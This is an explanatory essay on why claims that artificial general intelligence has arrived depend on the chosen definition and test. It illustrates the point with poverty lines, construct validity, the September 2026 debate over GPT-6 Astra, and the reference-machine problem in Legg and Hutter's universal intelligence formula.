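# Why a verdict on artificial general intelligence depends on the definition and the test, and why benchmarks saturate before the ability is understood

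## What it takes to measure a threshold

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability, unlike a program that only plays chess or only filters spam. Several AI companies say it is their goal. Researchers disagree about how near it is and whether it already exists, often while citing the same test results. They disagree partly about what current systems can do and partly about what "broad" and "human-level" should mean. Test results alone cannot settle the question of what those terms should mean.

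The term "artificial general intelligence" came before any agreed definition. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how self-replicating factories and automated military production might destabilise relations between armed states. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. His description therefore compares machines with both brains and workers. The term spread after it was proposed again in about 2002, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on AI with human-level breadth. In an interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel explained that he thought their working title, "Real AI", was too edgy because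 narrow AI is real AI too. He asked friends for alternatives, and the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel admits that he has doubts about the term because no real-world intelligence is ever totally general and nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

### A poverty line

The same difficulty is easier to see with poverty, because income is easy to measure. An invented household of one adult has a disposable income of €10,000 a year, in a country where the median income is €15,000. One ministry prices a fixed basket of food, housing, heating and clothing at €12,000 and counts anyone who cannot afford it as poor. The household is €2,000 below this absolute line, so the ministry counts it as poor. The statistics office uses the same correct income figure but draws its line at 60% of median income, which is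 €9,000, so it does not count the household as poor.

If other people's incomes then rise until the median reaches €20,000, while the basket still costs €12,000, the relative line moves up to €12,000. The household drops below it, though it earns and buys the same as before.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, actually uses the 60% line to count people "at risk of poverty", after adjusting incomes for household size. Eurostat's *At-risk-of-poverty rate* (2025) warns that the indicator measures low income relative to other residents of the country, which does not necessarily mean a low standard of living.

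In this example, poverty is what measurement theorists call the *construct*, the property someone wants to measure. The *operationalisation* is the procedure for measuring it, which specifies what income counts, which benefits to include, and how to adjust for household size. A *threshold definition* states what to measure and how much of it is enough or, in this case, too little.

In AI testing, a *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A rough equivalent for households would be a checklist of ten necessities, such as a bed, a stove and a winter coat, with a point for each. As the country grows richer, more households score nine or ten, until the list no longer separates those who live comfortably from those who barely get by. A benchmark reaches *saturation* in the same way, when the best scores crowd near the maximum and no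 longer reliably distinguish the top performers. From a saturated checklist alone, researchers can't tell whether poverty has gone or whether the poor now lack something that was never on the list, such as a secure tenancy.

### The argument in steps

1. Anyone who claims that something has crossed a threshold needs a quantity, a scale, a cut-off and a set of test conditions. For Eurostat's line these are disposable income, its ratio to the national median, 60%, and a count taken after social transfers.
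2. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" supplies none of the four. It leaves open which tasks make a system general, which humans set the level, and what tools, time and help the system may have.
3. People have filled these gaps in different ways, and their definitions can yield opposite verdicts on the same system.
4. Where that happens, the bare statement "AGI has arrived" has no settled truth value, and neither has "AGI has not arrived". Each becomes true or false once the speaker supplies what is missing.
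5. Even then, the tasks in a test only stand in for the ability that the definition concerns. A pass supports the verdict as far as there is evidence that the score measures that ability, and no further.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a preprint by a single researcher (Aguilera Briones, 2026), comes close to the first four steps. It points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" involves at least three unstated choices: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The choice of tasks has also changed. According to *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, in Science News, AGI at first meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics lagged behind, most of the field narrowed this to tasks a person could do at a computer,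 and more recently to most of the "economically valuable" ones. A system could come to count as AGI under these changing definitions without itself changing, much as the household came to count as poor on an unchanged income.

People regularly use words with unstated thresholds and make themselves understood, which is a valid objection to step 4. Nobody needs to choose a poverty line to know that a billionaire is not poor, or a definition of AGI to know that a pocket calculator falls short of it. When every serious definition gives the same verdict, a claim that names no definition is settled well enough. The argument therefore applies only to systems on which the definitions disagree, and that disagreement has to be shown case by case.

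### Vagueness and ambiguity

The gaps in step 2 are vagueness and ambiguity. A term is vague when people agree on the scale but not on where to set the threshold, and ambiguous, as used here, when they have not agreed on the scale.

Trading Economics' *Dispersion around the at Risk of Poverty threshold*, which republishes Eurostat data, puts 9.9% of the EU population below 50% of median income in 2025. The site's pages for the 60% and 70% lines give 16.3% and 24.0%. Lowering or raising the 60% line by ten points therefore removes or adds tens of millions of people, even though no one's income changes. The choice between the basket and the median is a case of ambiguity, because the two offices measure households on different scales.

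More data on incomes would not settle either choice. We already know the household's income to the euro, and a better survey could only show more precisely how far it lies from each candidate line. Data can sometimes show that the choice matters little, though. If hardly anyone had an income between 50% and 70% of the median, the exact cutoff within that range would make little difference. If the basket and the median picked out the same households, the two offices could stop arguing. People who expect all definitions of AGI to agree once systems become good enough at everything are making a similar prediction, and it may turn out true. Until it does, more test scores won't settle which definition to use.

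"AGI" has both defects. It is vague because a phrase such as "most economically valuable work" could mean 51% of it or 95%. It is ambiguous because the proposed definitions count different things. Aguilera Briones sorts them by what each counts as the achievement:

- Task performance: a system matches or beats people across many cognitive tasks.
- Economic substitution: a system can do most paid work at least as well as people do, and more cheaply.
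- Levels of capability: there is no single line, and a system gets a place on a grid of how well it performs and over how wide a range.
- Human psychometrics: a system matches a well-educated adult in every main ability that psychologists test.
- Learning efficiency: a system picks up unfamiliar tasks from little experience, as people do.
- Dropping the term: no single definition is available, or worth having, and people should discuss particular abilities and effects instead.

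Aguilera Briones writes of three well-known proposals, one each from the levels, psychometric and learning groups, "These are not three estimates of one quantity." He then tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. That performance could qualify them only under a task-performance definition. It was not enough under the levels, psychometric or learning definitions, and the economic definition could not be applied without evidence about labour substitution. The individual verdicts now deserve little weight, because they rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025 about systems that newer ones have overtaken, and because he chose the groups and did all the scoring himself. The disagreement between definitions is the more useful result. It remained when he regrouped them into those based on output and those based on the capacity behind it,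 although he concedes that regrouping by the same person is a weak check.

He also recalls that in 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in an early frontier model. The team and its critics largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted.

### From a score to an ability

Even if everyone agreed on one scale and one cut-off, they would still need a test, and a tempting shortcut is to treat the test as the definition. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman gave this idea its classic form in 1927. His laboratory had reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge broke down, so he had practical reasons to ask what "pressure" meant where nobody could measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes his answer: "the concept is synonymous with the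 corresponding set of operations". Strictly speaking, length measured by ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are then two concepts, but Bridgman allowed them to share a name as long as the two methods agreed wherever both could be used.

Philosophers have raised two objections to defining a concept by how it is measured, and both bear on AI tests. Carl Hempel argued that concepts would multiply without end, one for each way of measuring, and that science would lose the simple, unified account that scientists look for. Donald Gillies observed that if a method of measurement defines its concept, the method is automatically valid and nobody can ask whether it is a good one. If each benchmark defined its own AGI, a system could pass one and fail the next without any conflict between the results, and it would make no sense to complain that a benchmark tests the wrong thing. Yet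 people do make that complaint, and others understand it. "There's nothing about ARC that's general", the computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News about ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles meant to test flexible reasoning. He may be wrong about the puzzles, but he is not contradicting himself. Bridgman later conceded that his formula went too far when taken out of context.

Psychologists needed something less strict, because they wanted to measure traits such as anxiety for which no single procedure seemed adequate. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) supplied *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the intended trait, or construct. The paper's example is an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The correlation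 needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. But it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, since X might equally measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too.

The psychologist then finds that X also correlates at 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which counts against the rival reading. The case that X measures anxiety grows stronger as results fit what a theory of anxiety predicts, including which correlations should be absent. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that links a construct to other constructs and to observations. On their account, researchers can state how far the evidence supports a test's validity, but never that the test is simply valid.

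They also relay a point about coaching for tests. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and the pupil's schoolwork improves too, the gain is real and the test has measured it. If only the score rises, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. When developers train a model on problems much like those in a benchmark, the same question arises of whether its performance on other work improves along with its score.

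Careful scoring does not show that a test measures the intended ability. AI agents are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of several steps. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a finding that agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. Graders could all agree on that score, but it would not measure the ability to book flights. Psychology often fails to validate its tests too. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validation, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

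Validating a test also requires some prior agreement about what the term means. Cronbach and Meehl note that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Much of the argument over AGI involves the same kind of ambiguity.

They are more hopeful about vagueness than the example of the poverty line would suggest. They argue that constructs are vague partly because people do not yet know the laws that govern them, and that research can sharpen them. People first judged temperature by what felt hot, and the thermometer was in use well before kinetic theory explained why it worked. Research on machine abilities might sharpen its constructs in the same way if it shows which abilities go together and why, but one more score on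 an existing test does little to show this.

### What the argument leaves alone

The abilities of AI systems are real wherever people set the threshold for AGI. A program written by an AI system works just as well whether or not people call the system AGI, just as €10,000 buys the same groceries whether the poverty line is set above or below it. Recht and two other researchers told Science News that AI has already had large effects, good and bad, without any consensus on whether AGI is near or has already arrived.

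Some definitions still suit a given purpose better than others. An agency that hands out food has reason to prefer an absolute poverty line, while a researcher studying inequality has reason to prefer a relative one. Aguilera Briones draws similar distinctions for AGI. A regulator or a court needs a definition that lets independent evaluators reach the same verdict, a forecaster wants one tied to a trend that can be tracked, and someone designing a safety trigger should accept some false alarms in exchange for an early warning. A definition is useless for all three purposes if no system could fail it or if its proponent picks the tasks after seeing the results.

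## One system, several verdicts: GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can also write software and operate a computer. At the launch briefing the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In an interview about the model, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

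OpenAI was more restrained in writing. In the body of its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, "AGI" appears only in the name of a benchmark. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. When Brockman reshared Huang's post, he dated the AGI era to "this model, the last one, or the next one", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). That wording leaves open whether Astra was the system that reached AGI.

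A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and journal, examined both claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The society found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. That is true of their September statements, but both had been more specific earlier in the year.

Brockman had put OpenAI "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected AGI to be "jagged", much better at some things than at others, but still able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This is close to a threshold definition, but it leaves out how reliably the system must succeed. OpenAI's own scores for Astra include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. These scores aren't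 obvious evidence that Astra can do almost any such task, but they don't refute Brockman, because the tests may be harder than ordinary office work.

Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March, six months before Astra. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him about an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*). Huang answered that it was possible now, because "You said a billion" and "you didn't say forever". He had in mind an app that becomes hugely popular for a few months and then fades, and he put the chance of 100,000 such AI agents building another Nvidia at zero. Fridman's definition set a minimum value for the company but didn't specify how long the company had to last, and Huang's answer depended on that omission. By that answer, AGI existed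 before Astra did, so either Huang had a different standard in mind in September or Astra made no difference to his verdict.

Huang also had a commercial interest. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and The Next Web (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had just called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. Such an interest is a reason to want the standard in writing, preferably from someone who doesn't profit from the answer, though it doesn't make the claim false.

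### The replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, thought Astra looked like a genuine advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on launch day, Marcus (2026) wrote that success on ARC-AGI was impressive but no proof of AGI, and that he expected plenty of trouble on open-ended real-world tasks. He was sharper with Huang, complaining that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

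Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the latest version of ARC-AGI, depending on the *harness*, the software that decides what a model sees, remembers and may use during a test. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, called this meaningful progress towards generalisation but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", even though it had more reason than most to read a great deal into the result. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* summarises the reasons: the test environments are closed and deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

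Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities". He offered to eat his hat if testers found nothing trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Under his first standard, a single gap means Astra isn't AGI, whatever its benchmark scores. No individual person has all human cognitive capabilities, so that standard, read literally, is higher than human-level ability. The comparison with an eight-year-old is fairer, because most adults would meet that standard.

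Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, gave a different reason for not believing that Astra is AGI. She said that no definition or measurement construct is stable enough to judge it by. This is a sound reason for withholding a verdict, but it would not support the stronger claim that Astra falls short, because that claim also requires a stable definition.

### Astra against the proposed tests

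Since the claimants had named no test, the AGI Society compared Astra with the many tests that researchers had proposed, none of which is generally accepted. Some are thought experiments that predate current models. In the Coffee Test, for example, which is attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Others are benchmarks with published scores. The table below combines entries from the Society's review with the ratings and estimates discussed in the rest of this section.

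| Test or framework | What it evaluates | Result for Astra | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game (Turing) | Conversation equivalent to a human's | None | Earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Creating things the designers cannot account for through the design | None | Earlier GPT models only |
| Coffee Test (Wozniak) | Making coffee in an unfamiliar home | None | Software cannot take it without a robot body |
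| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments | 62.7% or 99.9%, by harness | Run on Astra by ARC Prize |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | Run on Astra, reported by OpenAI |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | Run on Astra, reported by OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level academic questions | 57.2% | Run on Astra, reported by OpenAI |
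| Levels of AGI (DeepMind) | Performance and breadth together | None | "Emerging" rating for earlier models |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Ten very different tasks, eight needed | Perhaps one or two | Marcus's estimate of 6 September, reported by Diario TI |

According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the Society concluded that the published evidence did not yet show that Astra had reached AGI. The Society's review separated direct results from earlier systems' results, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable test. An empty cell therefore means that evidence is missing and should not count as a failure.

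It is less clear whether Astra can be credited with its predecessors' results. It scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, on every capability test for which OpenAI's launch table gives both scores, which suggests that it kept the older models' abilities. But OpenAI chose those tests, and they mostly measure whether a model does work correctly. Passing for a human in conversation is a different skill, and a model trained to be fast and accurate could plausibly become worse at it.

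The Society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The Society treated this as evidence about OpenAI's research and only indirectly about Astra. That is right if the question is whether a single system is AGI. Some economic definitions, however, cover what "a system, or collection of systems" can do, in Aguilera Briones's phrase, and under those the two models' achievements might count together.

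Astra also did not lead on every benchmark, which makes it harder to date AGI to Astra. In OpenAI's own table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher on Humanity's Last Exam (65.0% against 57.2%) and on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (65.7 against 61.2), which combines several benchmarks. If that index were the test for AGI, any threshold low enough to include Astra would also include Fable 5.1.

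### DeepMind's levels

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI* in 2023, partly to avoid a single threshold for AGI. They rate a system on performance, which is how well it does compared with skilled adults, and breadth, which is whether it does so in one narrow field or over a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The researchers grade autonomy separately, so a system can rate highly even if people only use it as a tool.

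A chess program can be superhuman and still be narrow. To get a general rating at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most tasks in the range. A hypothetical system that beats 99% of skilled adults at programming and mathematics, but only 30% of them at most other mental work, would still be at the Emerging level.

DeepMind's researchers rated the frontier language models of their day "Emerging AGI" and said that "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached, came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Newer systems have long since replaced those models, so the old rating provides little information about Astra. A new rating would require a representative list of tasks and the scores of skilled adults on each. Aguilera Briones notes that the DeepMind researchers set out requirements for such a test suite but did not supply one.

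The research and advisory firm Forrester has called Astra competent, but on a different scale from DeepMind's. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* bases this verdict on Astra's ability to learn, collaborate and build tools. Forrester's analysts concede that the learning they saw lasts only for a session, that collaboration remains unreliable and that Astra needs close supervision. DeepMind's "Competent" level requires a system to perform as well as the median skilled person on most tasks, and Forrester's verdict does not establish that Astra does.

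### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus had his own list, from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. The bet covered ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2027, and they agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Some of the tasks are easy for most people, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the basics of an unfamiliar video game within hours. Others call for skilled professional work, such as writing legal briefs without invented cases or turning published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Three require a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery.

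On 3 September Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Three days later, answering Huang, he credited Astra with one or two. Business Today reports that Astra meets one or two, while Diario TI reports only that it could, so the figure is best treated as an estimate. The most likely candidates are the video games, which resemble the environments of ARC-AGI-3, and the formalising of proofs, which Astra had done some of for the Navier–Stokes work. Neither achievement satisfies the task as written, since one successful formalisation, for instance, does not show that a system can handle arbitrary proofs.

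Forrester's analysts accuse Marcus of moving the goalposts. They write that he helped to develop a definition of AGI based on the abilities of a well-educated adult, then argued from the bet, which includes several tasks that look more like superintelligence. The accusation is unfair about timing, since the bet is older than both Astra and that definition. The complaint that the tasks are too hard is stronger. To pass eight of the ten, a system must succeed at one or more of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, which hardly any human could do. A system could therefore fall short of eight and still have human-level ability. The list works better as a test of success, which is how Marcus and Brundage used it, because a system that passed eight would be hard to dismiss as narrow.

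### One claim under five kinds of definition

In September each commentator judged Astra by a different standard. Before Astra, Aguilera Briones had taken a more systematic approach, keeping one claim fixed and varying the definition of AGI. The claim, which he wrote as a composite of arguments circulating from 2023 to 2025, was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks.

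He first marked each family of definitions low, partial or high on five criteria:

- *Testable*: competent people could agree on whether a system has passed.
- *Breadth*: the definition requires a wide range of abilities, fixed in advance, or transfer to unfamiliar conditions.
- *Autonomy*: it is explicit about whether the system must set its own goals.
- *Comparison*: it specifies the people or standard to measure against.
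- *Stability*: the rule keeps its meaning over time.

| Family | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Is the claim certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the chosen tasks are accepted as broad enough |
| Economic substitution | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undetermined |
| Levels of capability | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
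| Human psychometrics | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

The claim was certified under only one family of definitions, and that family has the lowest marks. The low marks are less damning than they seem, because the breadth criterion penalises the freedom to choose tasks, which is what made certification possible. The marks also measure only how well a definition would serve for public verdicts. Aguilera Briones says that a low mark does not mean the definition misdescribes intelligence.

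His analysis of the phrase "well-educated adult" is more useful. Under a task-performance definition, a system has to beat this adult on a selection of tasks. Under the psychometric definition, it has to match the adult in every main mental ability, and the models tested in 2025 had severe deficits in some, notably in storing long-term memories. The claim combines the comparison group from the demanding psychometric definition with the lenient pass mark from the task-performance one. A model that wrote better essays than most graduates but couldn't remember users from one day to the next could pass the task-performance test and fail the psychometric one, even if everyone agreed on what it had done.

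Defenders of the claim reply that if a system already does most of what an educated adult is paid to do, demanding a human-like memory or success on contrived puzzles also changes the standard, this time to make it harder to meet. He does not try to refute this reply, but says it is an argument about which definition should have authority, and that people should make it openly. The reply does identify a real weakness in the strict definitions, under which a system could have already transformed most jobs and still not count as AGI.

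The verdicts are one researcher's scoring of evidence from 2024 and 2025, and at least one has since lost part of its basis. The learning family's verdict was negative partly because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The test conditions differed, so the gap between the two scores isn't an exact measure of improvement, but the 24% score is no longer a reason to withhold certification.

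His rules for selecting definitions also apply to the September verdicts. He did not score any use of "AGI" that had no measurable content, which would have excluded Huang's post. For the definitions he kept, he recorded separately who wrote them, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it and who may revise the rule. The same questions apply to the critics, since ARC Prize has an interest in keeping its benchmark programme relevant and Marcus stands to win a bet.

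### Whether the word already applies

Some people think the argument was over before Astra. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote in January that "generality has been achieved" and that nobody will be able to date the moment it happened. He reasoned that developers had built every earlier landmark system for a particular purpose, such as playing Go or predicting the shapes of proteins, while language models turned out to do a vast range of things. Sloan takes "general" as the opposite of "narrow" and sets no demanding level of performance. DeepMind's researchers could accept nearly all of this, since their "Emerging AGI" category also marks a system as general, but they would add that it is the lowest level of AGI.

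In February four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a *Nature* comment that AI already has human-level intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and, at greater length, in the essay *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. One of their two objections is that the comment succeeds only by redefining AGI. They argue that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that some people only later redefined it as success on benchmarks or the ability to do some share of paid work.

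Gubrud's 1997 description of artificial general intelligence already mentioned industrial and military work, so defining it by the work it can do is at least as old as the term. Even if the original meaning were clear, nobody would have to keep it.

Their other objection, which does not depend on history, is that high scores on individual, often well-known tasks are weak evidence that a system can cope with new ones, because it may score well through familiarity. This had more force against the models they were writing about than against Astra, which did well in environments that ARC Prize designed to be unfamiliar. Marcus acknowledged as much in September, when he praised Astra for building explicit models of the environments it explored. He wrote that the key question was how robust this capability is, and that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew much about how the system works.

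## A universal formula for intelligence that still depends on a choice

The verdicts on Astra differed largely because people judged it by different tasks. One way to avoid choosing tasks is to count every possible one. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI", tried this with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula that applies to any machine, animal or person and favours no culture or species. The formula has no cut-off for AGI, but anyone could add one if the scale itself were settled.

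### The formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that receives signals and chooses actions. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Chess or a maze would also be an environment. Legg and Hutter include every environment a computer program can specify, provided its rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

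The number of environments is infinite, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is preferable. They point out that IQ tests rely on the same principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

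K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The weight 2^(−K) halves with every extra bit, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits long has a weight of 1/1,024.

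But a program's length depends on the programming language it is written in. The *reference machine* fixes that language. It is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. Someone has to choose this machine from infinitely many.

The formula ranks simple cases sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, and ranks below a crude learning program that records which actions have led to reward. The top score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, which weights all environments by simplicity and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, which practical tests can approximate. That is a fair answer to the objection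 that K can't be computed, but the definition itself still depends on the choice of reference machine.

### Two agents and two machines

Suppose one environment is a maze and another is a card game. Agent A earns the full reward of 1 in the maze and nothing at cards, and agent B does the opposite. They do equally well everywhere else, so only these two environments determine which agent ranks higher. The first reference machine has a built-in instruction for drawing grids, which makes the maze shorter to program, and the second has one for shuffling cards, which does the same for the card game. The program lengths below are unrealistically small, but only the difference between them matters.

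| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 3 bits, weight 1/8 | 5 bits, weight 1/32 |
| Card game | 5 bits, weight 1/32 | 3 bits, weight 1/8 |
| Agent A's score from these two | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Agent B's score from these two | 1/32 | 1/8 |

On the first machine, A earns four times as much as B from the two environments, and on the second the ratio is reversed, though neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter admit that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, yet on the next page they call the measure objective because it "does not depend on any subjective criteria".

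The usual reply is that switching machines adds at most a constant to K, whichever environment is being measured. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program, and the constant is the length of that program. This is reassuring in data compression, where a hundred extra bits hardly matter to a file of a million bits. It is also reassuring in prediction, where switching machines adds only a fixed number to the limit on how many errors an ideal predictor makes over an endless sequence.

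It does not work for ranking agents. A constant added to K becomes a factor that multiplies the weights, and in the example a constant of two bits, a factor of four, was enough to reverse the order. A translation program of 100 bits would allow a factor of about 10^30. A few bits make the greatest relative difference to short programs, which also contribute most to the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) treats this weighting as a separate objection to the measure, because almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones.

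### What Leike and Hutter proved

Eight years later, Hutter himself helped to show how much depends on the machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used a slightly different version of the measure, in which later rewards count for less and all scores lie between 0 and 1. They proved four things about the choice of machine:

- For any agent that a computer can run, there is a machine on which it scores as close as you like to the maximum. This includes an agent that does nothing.
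- For any version of AIXI, there is a machine on which it scores as close as you like to 0 while the best score is close to 1.
- If the measure stays fixed, a version of AIXI built on a badly chosen machine can score as close as you like to the minimum.
- If rewards stop counting after a fixed number of steps, there is a machine on which all agents are equally good.

The second result has the simplest proof. Whatever action AIXI would choose first, one can construct an environment that gives no reward forever after that action and full reward forever after any other. One can then choose a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and leaves 0.1% for the original mixture of all environments. Every environment still has some weight, so the new mixture still counts as universal. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

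For the first and third results, Leike and Hutter used an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a set routine, but permanently stops giving reward if the agent departs from it. If AIXI initially gives this environment enough weight, it follows the routine unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Because it never departs, it never finds out whether departing would really end its rewards. They call this weighting a "dogmatic prior". With the wrong routine, AIXI would predict only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

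A small translation constant offers little protection here either. To make AIXI follow the routine whenever it promises more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the dogmatic machine needs, by the paper's figures, only about ten extra bits to run programs written for the original one. Translating in the other direction takes more bits because the program has to describe the routine, but a routine such as "do nothing" has a short description.

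Leike and Hutter concede that these machines are unnatural, and they did not prove that reasonable machines would lead to different verdicts on the agents people care about. But nobody has managed to say which machines are natural. The most serious attempt they cite, by Markus Müller in 2010, judged machines by how easily they can simulate one another and looked for a stable distribution over them, but no such distribution exists. Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translations to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

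Some evidence suggests the problem is milder in practice. For *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness built a working test by sampling random programs from one simple machine. Agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the machine left the results much the same. They had tried only this machine, and took its success at the first attempt as a hopeful sign. The scores agreed with prior expectations, which is the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl wanted for psychological tests, but those expectations also came from people with a view of which agents are intelligent.

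*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests treating the formula's dependence on the choice of machine as useful, because there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wanted to measure chess intelligence could choose a machine on which chess-like environments are the easiest to program, and Deep Blue might then score very well. This is a reasonable use of the formula, but it gives up on a measure free of human choices.

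Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. The example gives this some support, because a third agent that wins both in the maze and at cards earns 5/32 on either machine, more than A or B earns on either. But this argument works only for a limited set of environments. Leike and Hutter proved that over all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. There is always an environment that rewards the weaker-looking agent for a move its rival would not make. We can call one agent better overall only if we ignore such environments or give them little weight.

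### No free lunch

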